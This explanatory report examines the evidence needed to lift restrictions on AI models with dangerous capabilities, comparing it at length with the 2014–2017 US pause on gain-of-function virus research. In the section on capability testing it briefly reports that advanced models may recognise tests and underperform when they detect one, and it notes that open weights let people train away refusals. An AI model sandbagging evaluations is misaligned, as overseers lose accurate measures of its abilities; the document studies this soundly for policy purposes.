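# Criteria and evidence for lifting restrictions on AI models with dangerous capabilities

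## Restrictions on AI models and the ways of justifying their removal

A restriction on an AI model is any limit that a developer or government places on it because of what it can do. The usual reason is a dangerous capability, meaning one that could materially help someone cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer systems or developing a biological weapon. Since 2023, several companies that build the most advanced models have published safety frameworks describing how they intend to handle such capabilities. Most of these frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced cyber capabilities, and AI systems that act on their own, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

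Many frameworks contain what Holden Karnofsky called if-then commitments in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. If a model has a certain capability, the developer must delay release or further development until certain safeguards are in place. The level of ability that triggers the commitment is called a capability threshold. These commitments specify when a restriction begins, but it is harder to write exit criteria, the conditions that someone must meet before the restriction is lifted.

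The same problem arises outside AI. In 2014 the US government paused certain gain-of-function research, meaning experiments expected to make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. It lifted that pause in 2017 and began another in 2025. The first pause is a complete cycle of restriction and removal that can be compared with the AI cases, most of which date from 2026.

### Kinds of restriction

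The simplest restriction on a finished model is to withhold it. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, paused the general release of new models in late 2026 until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as harmful. Some withheld models may never be released. Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) reported such fears among staff at both companies.

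A developer can instead limit who may use a model. In September 2026, Google gave its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, a limited release rather than a public one, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Alternatively, the developer can open the model to everyone and block some uses with classifiers like Anthropic's. Governments can impose legal controls, such as the export controls the United States placed on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

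The remaining kind of restriction is a pause in development. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's newest model, while CyberScoop applied the six weeks to the model's release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January." This is a kind of exit criterion, but outsiders can't easily check whether the company is satisfied.

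### Four grounds for lifting a restriction

Someone who wants a restriction on an AI model lifted can make any of four arguments, each of which needs its own evidence: that the model is less capable than people feared, that safeguards now contain its dangerous capabilities, that it adds little to existing risks, or that its benefits justify the remaining risk.

To show that a capability is lower than feared, testers have to find out what the model can do at its best. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer describes an ideal experiment in which determined people without expertise try to produce a weapon with the model's help and are compared with a control group that lacks the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so researchers use proxies. Some are harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty. The most common, at least in 2024, were sets of questions about chemistry or biology, which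 are easier than the real task by design. A model that fails them probably could not coach a novice through the real task, but passing does not show that it could. These question sets can therefore provide reassurance only while models do badly on them.

Low scores can also mislead, because different prompts, further training or extra tools may bring out an ability that a hurried test missed. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which raises the possibility that a model underperforms when it detects a test. Conversely, a model that has memorised the answers looks more capable than it is, and a restriction based on its score will last longer than it should.

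The argument from safeguards depends on evidence from people who have tried to break them. Developers use red teams, groups that try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model, and count the safeguards as sufficient only if the team fails. The strength of this evidence depends on how good the team is. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, illustrates this with a red team that would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If that team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. If the team would instead succeed 85% of the time against the acceptable model, its failure cuts the odds by only a third. To learn the success rate against unsafe models, a laboratory has to test the team on a model known to have the capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but that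 almost none report the result.

Good test results on safeguards also become outdated. Srivastava (2026) argues in *R-BED* that test evidence applies to a configured system (the model with its prompts, tools, permissions and controls) and should have an expiry date, because a change to any of these parts can invalidate it. The biggest change is the theft or publication of the model's weights, the files that hold what it has learned, because anyone who has them can train the model to stop refusing requests. Built-in safeguards therefore provide little support for lifting restrictions on a model with open weights, which anyone can download and modify and nobody can recall.

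Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a framework for assessing it in open models and found that research at the time was insufficient to characterise it for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. Low marginal risk is a strong argument for lifting a restriction, because withholding a model protects hardly anyone if equivalent help is free to download or defenders have already repaired the weaknesses the model would find. Supporting that argument requires a direct comparison with existing tools, or proof that defenders have installed the better defences as well as invented them.

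Most of the trouble comes from the choice of baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. At least six of the thirteen safety frameworks the paper counted in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models. If the baseline moves with the market, risk can accumulate unnoticed. For example, if each release is allowed to add 10% to the risk left by the previous one, seven releases can nearly double the risk, though each increase looks small. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* therefore recommends that developers state whether they are comparing a model with the world before modern AI or with the riskiest models already available.

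Even a correct comparison may not support the conclusion. Williams and colleagues point out that a second dangerous model adds nothing to misuse only if bad actors know about the existing one, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both together. They think the last condition is unlikely to hold. The argument is even weaker for accidents, because the harm from bad health advice, for example, grows with the number of people who receive it. Percentages can also obscure the size of an increase. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

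Justifying a release by its benefits means accepting that it also carries a real risk. This requires an estimate of both the benefits and the risk, and a limit on how much risk is tolerable. Other industries have such limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the US aviation standard that failures preventing continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are proxies for risk that don't specify how likely or how severe the harm would be.

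Without those figures, the comparison of benefits and harms is imprecise and probably favours release. A company can document the benefits of a model it already sells to some customers, but no one can document a rare catastrophe before it happens. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions where uncertainty is high and many of the harms are hard to measure.

### What tests without failures prove

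Much of the evidence for lifting a restriction consists of tests in which nothing went wrong. Suppose testers make 300 attempts at misuse and the safeguards stop them all. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean results would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The testers can therefore rule out failure rates above roughly 1% at 95% confidence, but not rates of 0.5% or 0.1%.

In general, the highest failure rate *p* still compatible with *n* clean trials solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Doctors have long used this shortcut. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero. The number of trials climbs quickly as the tolerable rate falls:

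| Clean trials needed | Failure rate ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 29 | 10% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |
| 299,572 | 0.001% |

Even a 1% failure rate in a safeguard matters when attackers can try again, because someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

Kaur compared eight public test suites with these requirements. Most are large enough for failures that occur once in a hundred trials, but all are far too small for rare ones. A model that fails once in a thousand trials would show no failures on one well-known suite of 313 prompts 73% of the time. For failures rarer than about one in 70,000, even 100,000 trials without a failure would shift the odds between a model that fails at that rate and one that fails half as often by less than a factor of two. For such harms, Kaur advises requiring other kinds of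 evidence instead of bigger benchmarks.

The calculation is also valid only if the trials are independent. Test writers often produce many variations on one template, and a model that refuses one variation is likely to refuse the others. With 25 variations per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, 300 prompts provide about as much information as 88 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to about 3.4%. Prompts that each build on the last answer are not independent either, so an expert who sends a hundred of them in sequence has run one trial.

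Representativeness is a harder condition to meet. Three hundred trials without a failure limit the failure rate only for attacks drawn from the same pool as the tests. The safeguard might still fail every time against attacks of another kind. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) examines a partial remedy, statistical bounds on the chance of meeting a type of failure that testers have not yet seen. One of these bounds uses the number of failure types seen exactly once, because if there are many, there are probably others not yet seen. However, the paper's simulations drew at random from a fixed set of 4,961 recorded sessions, which is not how an attacker looks for something new.

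### The costs of lifting too early and too late

If a restriction ends too early, most of the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision, such as the patients of a hospital whose network attackers have shut down. If it ends too late, security teams lack a tool for finding their own weaknesses, researchers work more slowly, and the developer loses sales and perhaps its lead over a less careful rival. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledged that holding the technology back deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast is reckless.

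The harm from lifting a restriction too early is easier to see than the harm from lifting it too late. Investigators can often count the victims of an attack, but hardly anyone can name the people whom an earlier release would have helped. A developer also bears much of the loss from a delay but only a fraction of the harm from a catastrophe, which is a reason to doubt its judgement about timing even when its tests are sound. Government officials have nearly the opposite incentive, since the public will blame them more readily for a disaster than for a delay.

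The amount of testing needed depends on how much worse an unsafe release is than a needless delay. Under Kaur's decision rule, someone who thinks it is 100 times as bad should release a model only when the odds that it is unsafe are below 1 in 100. If "unsafe" means a 1% failure rate, "acceptable" means half that, and the two start out equally likely, reaching those odds takes 915 trials without a failure. If the unsafe rate is 0.1%, it takes 9,204. Someone who thinks an unsafe release is only 10 times as bad as a needless delay needs about half as many trials. Two honest parties can therefore read the same test report and reach opposite decisions because they weigh the two mistakes differently.

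### Burden of proof and safety cases

Developers can restrict a model when they only suspect that it has dangerous capabilities. Williams and colleagues note that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in May 2025 while still determining whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. Acting early is sensible when tests are slow and the possible harm is large. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer describes leaving a buffer for this reason, so that developers start safeguards when a threshold looks near.

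Restricting a model shifts the burden of proof. Someone who wants a restriction has to point to a danger, but someone who wants to remove one has to show that the model is safe enough. Tests for rare harms mostly yield inconclusive evidence, which isn't enough to justify either step. As a result, one model may stay restricted while an equally dangerous one stays unrestricted.

There is a good case for putting the burden of proof on the developer, which knows the model best and profits from its release. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) observe in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that food and drug regulation does not let manufacturers be the sole judges of their products' safety. But if a harm is too rare for any affordable test to detect, the developer may be unable to prove the model safe, and requiring proof would amount to a permanent ban. Voluntary restrictions can be too easy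 to lift, because the company that must meet the burden also decides whether it has done so.

Engineers in safety-critical industries meet this kind of burden with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. *Safety Cases* (2024) sorts the arguments into four types: inability (the model cannot cause the harm), control (outside measures would stop it), trustworthiness (the model would not cause the harm even if it could) and deference (reliance on AI advisers that have proved credible). Inability and control correspond to the arguments from low capability and from safeguards. The list rightly omits marginal risk and benefits, since a developer who relies on them is arguing that a release is acceptable despite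 a danger. Scope matters a great deal when a restriction is loosened by degrees, because a safety case for a few vetted partners does not carry over to the public, and one that relies on particular safeguards needs fresh evidence when the developer changes them.

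## How the 2014 pause on gain-of-function research was imposed

The first US pause on gain-of-function research grew out of a dispute over two papers on H5N1 bird flu. By 2011 the virus was killing large numbers of birds and had killed more than half of the few people who had caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, both with US government funding, then produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu studies. The teams submitted their results to *Science* and *Nature*, and US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) whether the journals should publish them.

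### The advice on publication and its reversal

The NSABB advises the government on legitimate biological research that someone could misuse. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) notes that the board had no legal power over the journals. In December 2011 it recommended that they publish the findings without the details that would help someone do harm. In March 2012 it changed its advice, voting unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's after some clarifications.

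NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains the reversal. Both scientists had revised their papers, and the board had received unpublished data and a classified briefing. The majority concluded that nobody could readily misuse the papers, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. It also expected the findings to help health agencies watch for dangerous strains and worried that withholding them would damage international cooperation on flu. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper could enable misuse in the near term and that the altered virus appeared to be as harmful as the original.

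The majority therefore argued both that the danger was lower than feared and that the benefits were worth having. But 18 experts who had read the same manuscript and heard the same briefing still disagreed about how dangerous it was. Outsiders couldn't settle the disagreement because some of the new evidence was secret.

The board also acknowledged that publication was the wrong stage to ask the question, and wrote that funders and scientists should identify such risks early in a project. It found no specific guidelines for deciding whether to do such experiments with flu, and asked the government to provide some.

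### The researchers' own moratorium, 2012 to 2013

In January 2012, while the board's first advice still stood, 39 flu researchers including Fouchier and Kawaoka agreed to stop work that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. In a letter quoted in CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, they promised a 60-day pause to give governments and other organisations time for discussion, but the pause lasted a year.

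In January 2013 the 39 signatories and one new one declared the moratorium over. CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reported their reasons, which were that they had used the time to explain the benefits of the work and the precautions in their laboratories, and that governments had had a chance to review their policies. In their letter, *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* (Fouchier and García-Sastre), they wrote that the moratorium's aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others." They also argued that because such a virus may emerge in nature, "the benefits of this work outweigh the risks," and that researchers with the necessary approvals had "a public-health responsibility" to resume, as quoted in WGBH's *Scientists put an end to moratorium on bird flu research* (2013).

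The United States was among the countries that were not ready because it was still writing its rules for funding such experiments, so Kawaoka could not restart. Fouchier told reporters that the group had not waited because nobody knew how long the Americans would take. He planned within weeks to resume the part of his work that had other funding.

Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the decision "premature and irresponsible". He objected that nobody had independently assessed the risks and benefits, and that scientists and funders with a stake in the work had dominated the year's meetings. A *Nature* editorial credited the moratorium with bringing more scrutiny to claims about public health benefits, but agreed that an independent analysis was still lacking.

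The critics had the stronger argument. The possibility that a virus might emerge naturally does not show how much risk a laboratory adds by making it first, and the letter's claim that the benefits outweighed the risks required an estimate of both. The signatories were also judging whether they had met their own conditions, as a company does when it lifts a voluntary restriction on its own model.

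A month later, in February 2013, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the parent department of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), issued a framework for funding H5N1 experiments of this type. Epstein lists its seven mandatory criteria. They required, among other things, that the virus could arise through natural evolution, that no safer method could answer the same question, and that the laboratory could manage the safety and security risks. Officials above the funding agency reviewed each proposal. In August 2013 HHS extended the framework to H7N9, another bird flu that had begun to kill people in China. So more than a year before the pause, the government already had written criteria for the kind of work that had started the dispute.

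### The accidents of 2014 and the call for a halt

A series of accidents reopened the question in 2014. NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported that laboratories had shipped live anthrax samples that should have been inactivated, that vials of smallpox virus had turned up 35 years after they should have been destroyed or moved, and that a mild strain of bird flu had been contaminated with H5N1.

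None of these incidents involved an enhanced pathogen, but they were relevant to gain-of-function research because the case for allowing it depends heavily on assurance that the viruses will not escape the laboratory. The incidents were evidence about how well people handle dangerous material, and Epstein notes that they happened in government laboratories whose procedures should have been among the best anywhere.

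In response, a group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group said in a public statement that researchers should curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until there had been a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of the risks, benefits and safer alternatives. *Dual Use and Gain-of-Function Research Oversight Policy* (Wolinetz, 2020) also quotes the group's general standard that the expected net benefits of any experiment should outweigh its risks.

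A second group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such research was essential and that scientists could do it safely. The group doubted that anyone could weigh the risks and benefits accurately, because the results of research are often unexpected. It wanted society to rely on well-run, well-staffed facilities "as opposed to limiting the types of experiments that are done."

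The difficulty of measurement favours either side less clearly than Scientists for Science implied. It leaves supporters of the research unable to show that the benefits justify the risk, but it could also make a halt permanent, so much depended on how much evidence the government would require to lift it.

### What the pause covered

The White House and HHS announced the pause on 17 October 2014. The announcement, HHS's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014), stopped new federal funding for projects that officials could reasonably expect to give influenza, SARS or MERS viruses "enhanced pathogenicity and/or transmissibility in mammals via the respiratory route". The pause surprised many researchers and left them unsure how to proceed, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*.

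The pause worked through federal funding, which limited its reach. The government only asked privately funded scientists to stop, and it had no power over foreign laboratories that did not take American grants. Fouchier's Dutch laboratory took American grants and received stop-work orders. The pause covered only influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, although the announcement said the coming review might suggest adding other pathogens. It exempted tests of naturally occurring viruses unless the tests were likely to make a virus more dangerous.

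The rules varied even among federally funded projects already under way. HHS said in a November 2014 question-and-answer sheet that work under contracts had stopped, while the pause was voluntary for scientists with grants. However, NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) ruled out continuation funding as well as new awards, so a grant holder who carried on would eventually run out of money.

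The pause's gap for privately funded research is hard to defend on safety grounds, because an experiment's risk of causing an outbreak does not depend on who paid for it. The gap may also be large. *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) cites an estimate that a quarter of human pathogen research in the United States takes place in the private sector, though only a small part of that would be the disputed kind of gain-of-function work.

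The definition seems to have covered more federally funded research than the government intended. KPBS's *Scientists Fight For Superbug Research As U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014) reported complaints that scientists made to the NSABB within days. Stacey Schultz-Cherry, a flu researcher, said that her stop-work order included surveillance of circulating flu viruses. Kanta Subbarao, who worked at NIH's infectious disease institute, said that the pause would stop her from developing a mouse model for testing MERS drugs during a MERS outbreak. Creating such a model means adapting the virus so that it sickens mice. Because mice are mammals, the work fell under the definition even if the adapted virus was no more harmful to people.

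The November sheet corrected some of this by stating that surveillance should generally continue. It also confirmed that the pause applied to every influenza virus, including mild ones. *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* (Shea, 2014) reported fears among scientists that a broad or poorly defined ban might extend to modifying seasonal flu for vaccine research.

### Exemptions and the decisions of NIH staff

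The pause affected few projects. NIH first identified 18 that it might cover, and Shea counted at least 14 institutions that received letters about them. By comparison, the NIH institute that funded most such work had awarded 1,008 grants in the 2013 financial year. When the pause ended, NIH director Francis Collins put the total at 21 projects, 10 of which had received exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Five of the exempted projects concerned flu and five MERS, according to TheBlaze (2017), citing the *New York Times*.

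Seven of the ten exemptions came in the first two months of the pause. CIDRAP's *News Scan for Dec 18, 2014* (2014) listed five for MERS and two for flu, and added that NIH had not yet refused a request. The formal test was strict, requiring the head of the funding agency to determine in writing that the research was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". Epstein stresses "urgently", because necessary research that could wait for the new policy did not qualify.

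The MERS researchers could point to an outbreak, but they also argued at a National Academies meeting in December 2014 that their changes were likely to make the virus worse only for mice. This persuaded Thomas Inglesby, a prominent critic of the bird flu experiments, that it would be reasonable to end the pause for coronaviruses altogether, according to KPBS's *NIH Allows Restart Of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014). NIH approved the exemptions the next day. Inglesby's reasoning was about whether the pause should cover the work, not whether the work was urgent. The exemption procedure was designed for emergencies, but it seems to have been used partly to correct an overly broad definition of the research to be paused.

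Deciding whether a project fell under the pause was a separate, less formal step. Scientists who reviewed grant applications flagged possible gain-of-function work without changing the applications' scores. NIH programme officials then judged whether the work met the definition and could steer an applicant towards other experiments. The funding agency decided unclear cases individually.

U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes one such decision by NIH, using 2016 emails that the campaign group obtained through a lawsuit. EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, had proposed work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology on hybrids of bat coronaviruses related to SARS and MERS. It argued that its viruses were SARS-like, not SARS, and were unlikely to be more harmful. An NIH official asked more than a dozen colleagues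 whether they had concerns. Several replied in a line or so that they had none, and one wrote that the SARS-like viruses were "technically not covered by the pause."

NIH let the work proceed on condition that EcoHealth stop and report at once if a hybrid virus grew beyond an agreed limit. A hybrid later exceeded that limit in mice. In 2024 HHS suspended the grant, partly because EcoHealth had not immediately stopped the work and reported the result. The viruses involved were too distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 to have been its source.

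U.S. Right to Know attributes the decision to lax oversight, and Ebright called it a clear violation of the pause. NIH concluded that the project did not meet the pause's definition, and the Congressional Research Service records that some scientists agree, because the unmodified virus could already infect human cells. The exchange of emails was thin for such a decision, but the definition, which had stopped flu surveillance two years earlier, also left NIH staff a lot of discretion. It did not make clear whether "SARS viruses" included close relatives, and its test of what officials could reasonably anticipate allowed them to rely on the applicant's own prediction.

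### The stated end of the pause

According to the announcement, the pause would last until a "robust and broad deliberative process", including a study of risks and benefits, had led to a new government policy on gain-of-function research. HHS planned to spend six months getting advice from the NSABB and the National Academies and three more writing the policy.

One advantage of this condition was that anyone could see whether the government had met it. But it set no requirements for the policy's contents or the study's findings. A lax policy would end the pause just as a strict one would, and without a policy the pause would continue even if the study found most of the work safe. The government also did not say in the announcement what would happen if the year ran out.

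The announcement also did not explain what was wrong with the 2013 criteria. Kawaoka already had government approval for further H5N1 experiments when the pause stopped them. "I do not know what else is needed," he wrote to NPR, adding that critics who wanted zero risk would never be satisfied. Fouchier did not expect the figures to settle anything and thought the outcome would be "a judgment call by someone, somewhere." Both had an interest in resuming, but the announcement gave them no standard to meet.

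Paul Duprex, a virologist at Boston University, opposed the pause but was reassured in October 2014 that the process was "not open-ended". The pause lasted more than three years, until NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended it on 19 December 2017, the day HHS issued its new review rules, the P3CO framework. In CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, Duprex said that colleagues' work had been in limbo and scientists had spent much of their time justifying it. WNYC's *NIH Lifts Ban On Research That Could Make Deadly Viruses Even Worse* (2017) reported that some had wondered whether laboratories overseas would do the experiments instead. Nobody in these accounts estimated how much research was lost. The government controlled the timetable but was little affected when it slipped.

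The condition for ending the pause was also only loosely connected to the reason for it. The government had paused funding because its own laboratories had mishandled anthrax, smallpox and bird flu. It ordered separate reviews of laboratory safety that year, but did not make the return of funding depend on their findings.

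## The review of gain-of-function risks and benefits, 2014 to 2016

HHS had planned to gather outside advice on gain-of-function research in six months, but the process took 19, from October 2014 to May 2016. Wolinetz counted eight public meetings, about 100 invited speakers and panellists, and interviews with some 50 experts. By the end, the government could describe the problem much better than in 2014, but it still had no reliable figure for how dangerous the research was.

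### The NSABB's mandate and the public meetings

The NSABB's *Framework for Risk and Benefit Assessments of GOF Research* (2015) sets out the board's two tasks, which were to advise on the design of a risk and benefit assessment and then to recommend a "conceptual approach" to evaluating proposed studies. Its mandate did not include deciding whether the paused experiments were safe enough to resume, or what result would justify resuming them. The board proposed a procedure, as was likely given these instructions.

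The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, held two public meetings alongside the board's own. The first, in December 2014, dealt mainly with how to design the assessment, according to the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research*. The National Academies' *Gain-of-function research* (2016) summarises the second meeting, in March 2016, which covered the board's draft recommendations. Between the two meetings, scientists argued in print over whether anyone could quantify the risk.

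### Two estimates of the risk from one laboratory

Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby wanted the government to require numbers. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, offered an example of how to produce them. They estimated the deaths to expect from one year's work in one laboratory on flu viruses that are both lethal and able to spread between people:

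expected deaths = chance of a laboratory infection × chance that it spreads widely × deaths in the resulting pandemic

They estimated the chance of infection from US accident reports for 2004 to 2010. These recorded four infections over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year, in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels of containment. They put the chance of spread at 5% to 60%, drawing partly on a simulation in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013), which gave roughly 10% to 20%. Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, which was about 7 billion at the time of the estimate. The virus might kill 1% of the people it infected if it were much weaker than H5N1, or 60% if it were as lethal as H5N1 appeared to be.

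Multiplying the low values together, and then the high values, gives:

- Low: 0.002 × 0.05 × (0.24 × 7 billion × 0.01) = 0.0001 × 16.8 million ≈ 1,700 deaths per laboratory-year
- High: 0.002 × 0.60 × (0.38 × 7 billion × 0.60) = 0.0012 × 1.6 billion ≈ 1.9 million deaths per laboratory-year

The paper's own figures were 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths. It first gave the pandemic's death toll as 2 million to 1.4 billion, which does not follow from its inputs, and a later correction changed the totals. A second set of records, from laboratories at NIH's infectious disease institute, showed three infections in 634,500 hours of work. That rate is about 1% per full-time worker per year, which implies roughly 8,000 to 10 million expected deaths per worker-year.

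Lipsitch and Inglesby called the calculation illustrative and gave reasons it might be too high or too low. Most such work takes place in laboratories with extra precautions, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. But the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other safety levels, so the true infection rate at level 3 was probably higher than 0.2%.

Fouchier, whose ferret experiments had helped start the controversy, replied in January 2015. Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, began with the same US accident reports but adjusted the figures for the precautions in his own laboratory in Rotterdam, where ten people had access. None of the infections in the reports involved a virus, so he took the starting rate as less than one in 70,000 worker-years, or 0.014% a year for ten workers. He then reduced it step by step:

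- Chance of infection: 0.00014 × 0.1 × 0.35 × 0.2 ≈ 0.000001 per laboratory-year, or one infection in a million years
- Chance of spread, starting from 60%: 0.60 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00003
- Chance of both: 0.000001 × 0.00003 = 3 × 10⁻¹¹ per laboratory-year, or once in 33 billion years

He called this risk negligible, since the Earth is only about 5 billion years old. Fouchier did not estimate deaths, and he thought the tolls in the earlier paper unrealistic. But even if an escape killed 1.6 billion people, his probability would imply only about 0.05 expected deaths per laboratory-year, compared with 1.9 million. The two high-end results differ by a factor of about 40 million, and every part of the gap comes from an identifiable assumption:

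| Assumption in Fouchier's calculation | Basis | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lower starting rate of infection | No viral infections in the US reports; only ten workers | 14-fold |
| Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | His own assumption | 10-fold |
| Vaccinated staff | 65% efficacy in the general population | 3-fold |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 80% efficacy in earlier studies | 5-fold |
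| Infected staff shed less virus | Assumed from studies of vaccines and drugs | 100-fold |
| Quarantine | One contact or none, instead of about 100 | 100-fold |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | His own assumption | 2-fold |

The two biggest reductions are 100-fold each, one for drugs and vaccines and the other for quarantine. In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby used clinical data to estimate that drugs and vaccines together would make an infected worker only five to eight times less infectious. They found no data to support the figure for quarantine.

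The way Fouchier combined the numbers is a bigger problem than their size. Quarantine and drugs work only if someone notices the exposure. Suppose one infection in 100 goes unnoticed. Nobody isolates or treats that worker, so the two measures together can't reduce the chance of spread by more than 100-fold, however well they work in the other 99 cases. Vaccination would still help, but Lipsitch and Inglesby's best guess was that a well-matched vaccine cuts infectiousness by only about 40%. Fouchier's result depends on a 10,000-fold reduction. Unnoticed infections are plausible, because an earlier review had found no direct cause for most laboratory infections.

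His calculation also assumed that any accident would happen inside his laboratory. In the CDC accidents of 2014, workers sent dangerous material out of secure laboratories because they wrongly believed it was harmless. The sender's safety cabinets and vaccines don't protect the people who receive such material. Gavin Huntley-Fenner, who spoke at the first National Academies meeting, wrote that "we need to plan as though human error is inevitable", since even experienced workers get tired and cut corners.

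Fouchier's starting rate was statistically flawed because, after *n* years of work without an infection, he took 1/*n* as the upper bound instead of Eypasch and colleagues' 3/*n*. He also excluded bacterial infections but counted the years that laboratories spent working on bacteria. Lipsitch and Inglesby added that many workers counted in the original 0.2% had already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so subtracting the benefit of these measures counted it twice.

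Fouchier's claim that viruses adapted to ferrets would spread poorly in people was reasonable, but it weakened the case for his own research. Scientists had justified the ferret experiments as a way to predict which bird flu viruses might cause a human pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby supposed that only a quarter of the strains that spread in ferrets are dangerous to people. The risk of making such strains would then be a quarter as large, which by their estimate is still very high, and three out of four public health warnings based on the strains would be false.

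In *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"* (April 2015), Fouchier accepted three of the objections: the 10-fold reduction needed further analysis, vaccines were not readily available for some bird flu viruses, and biosafety measures could not stop someone from deliberately removing a virus from the laboratory. He did not withdraw the two 100-fold reductions.

Fouchier was answering another critic, Lynn Klotz of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. In *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time*, Klotz (2015) had multiplied Fouchier's infection rate by 30 laboratories, ten years and a 10% chance of spread, which gives a 0.003% chance of a pandemic. If the pandemic killed 140 million people, as Klotz supposed, the expected toll would be 4,200 deaths. Fouchier objected that Klotz had no rationale for the 10%, and that just over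 a handful of laboratories did such work. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* puts the number of laboratories at 14 in 2017. The number of laboratories matters much less than the chance of spread, because with six laboratories instead of 30 the expected toll is still 840.

Lipsitch and Inglesby's original estimate is easier to defend than Fouchier's, but its high end is more than 1,000 times its low end, mostly because nobody knew how lethal the virus would be. Fouchier's is too low to take literally. Citing work by Toby Ord and colleagues, Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that when a calculation gives a very small probability, the chance that the calculation is wrong may be larger. If there were a one-in-a-million chance that Fouchier's reasoning failed and the true risk was 0.1% a year, that possibility alone would contribute over 30 times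 the risk he calculated.

### The Gryphon Scientific study

The official assessment avoided much of this dispute by asking a different question. CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate* reported that NIH awarded a $1.1 million contract to Gryphon Scientific, a Maryland consulting firm, in March 2015. The NSABB approved its guidance for the study in May, and the firm released a 1,001-page draft in December.

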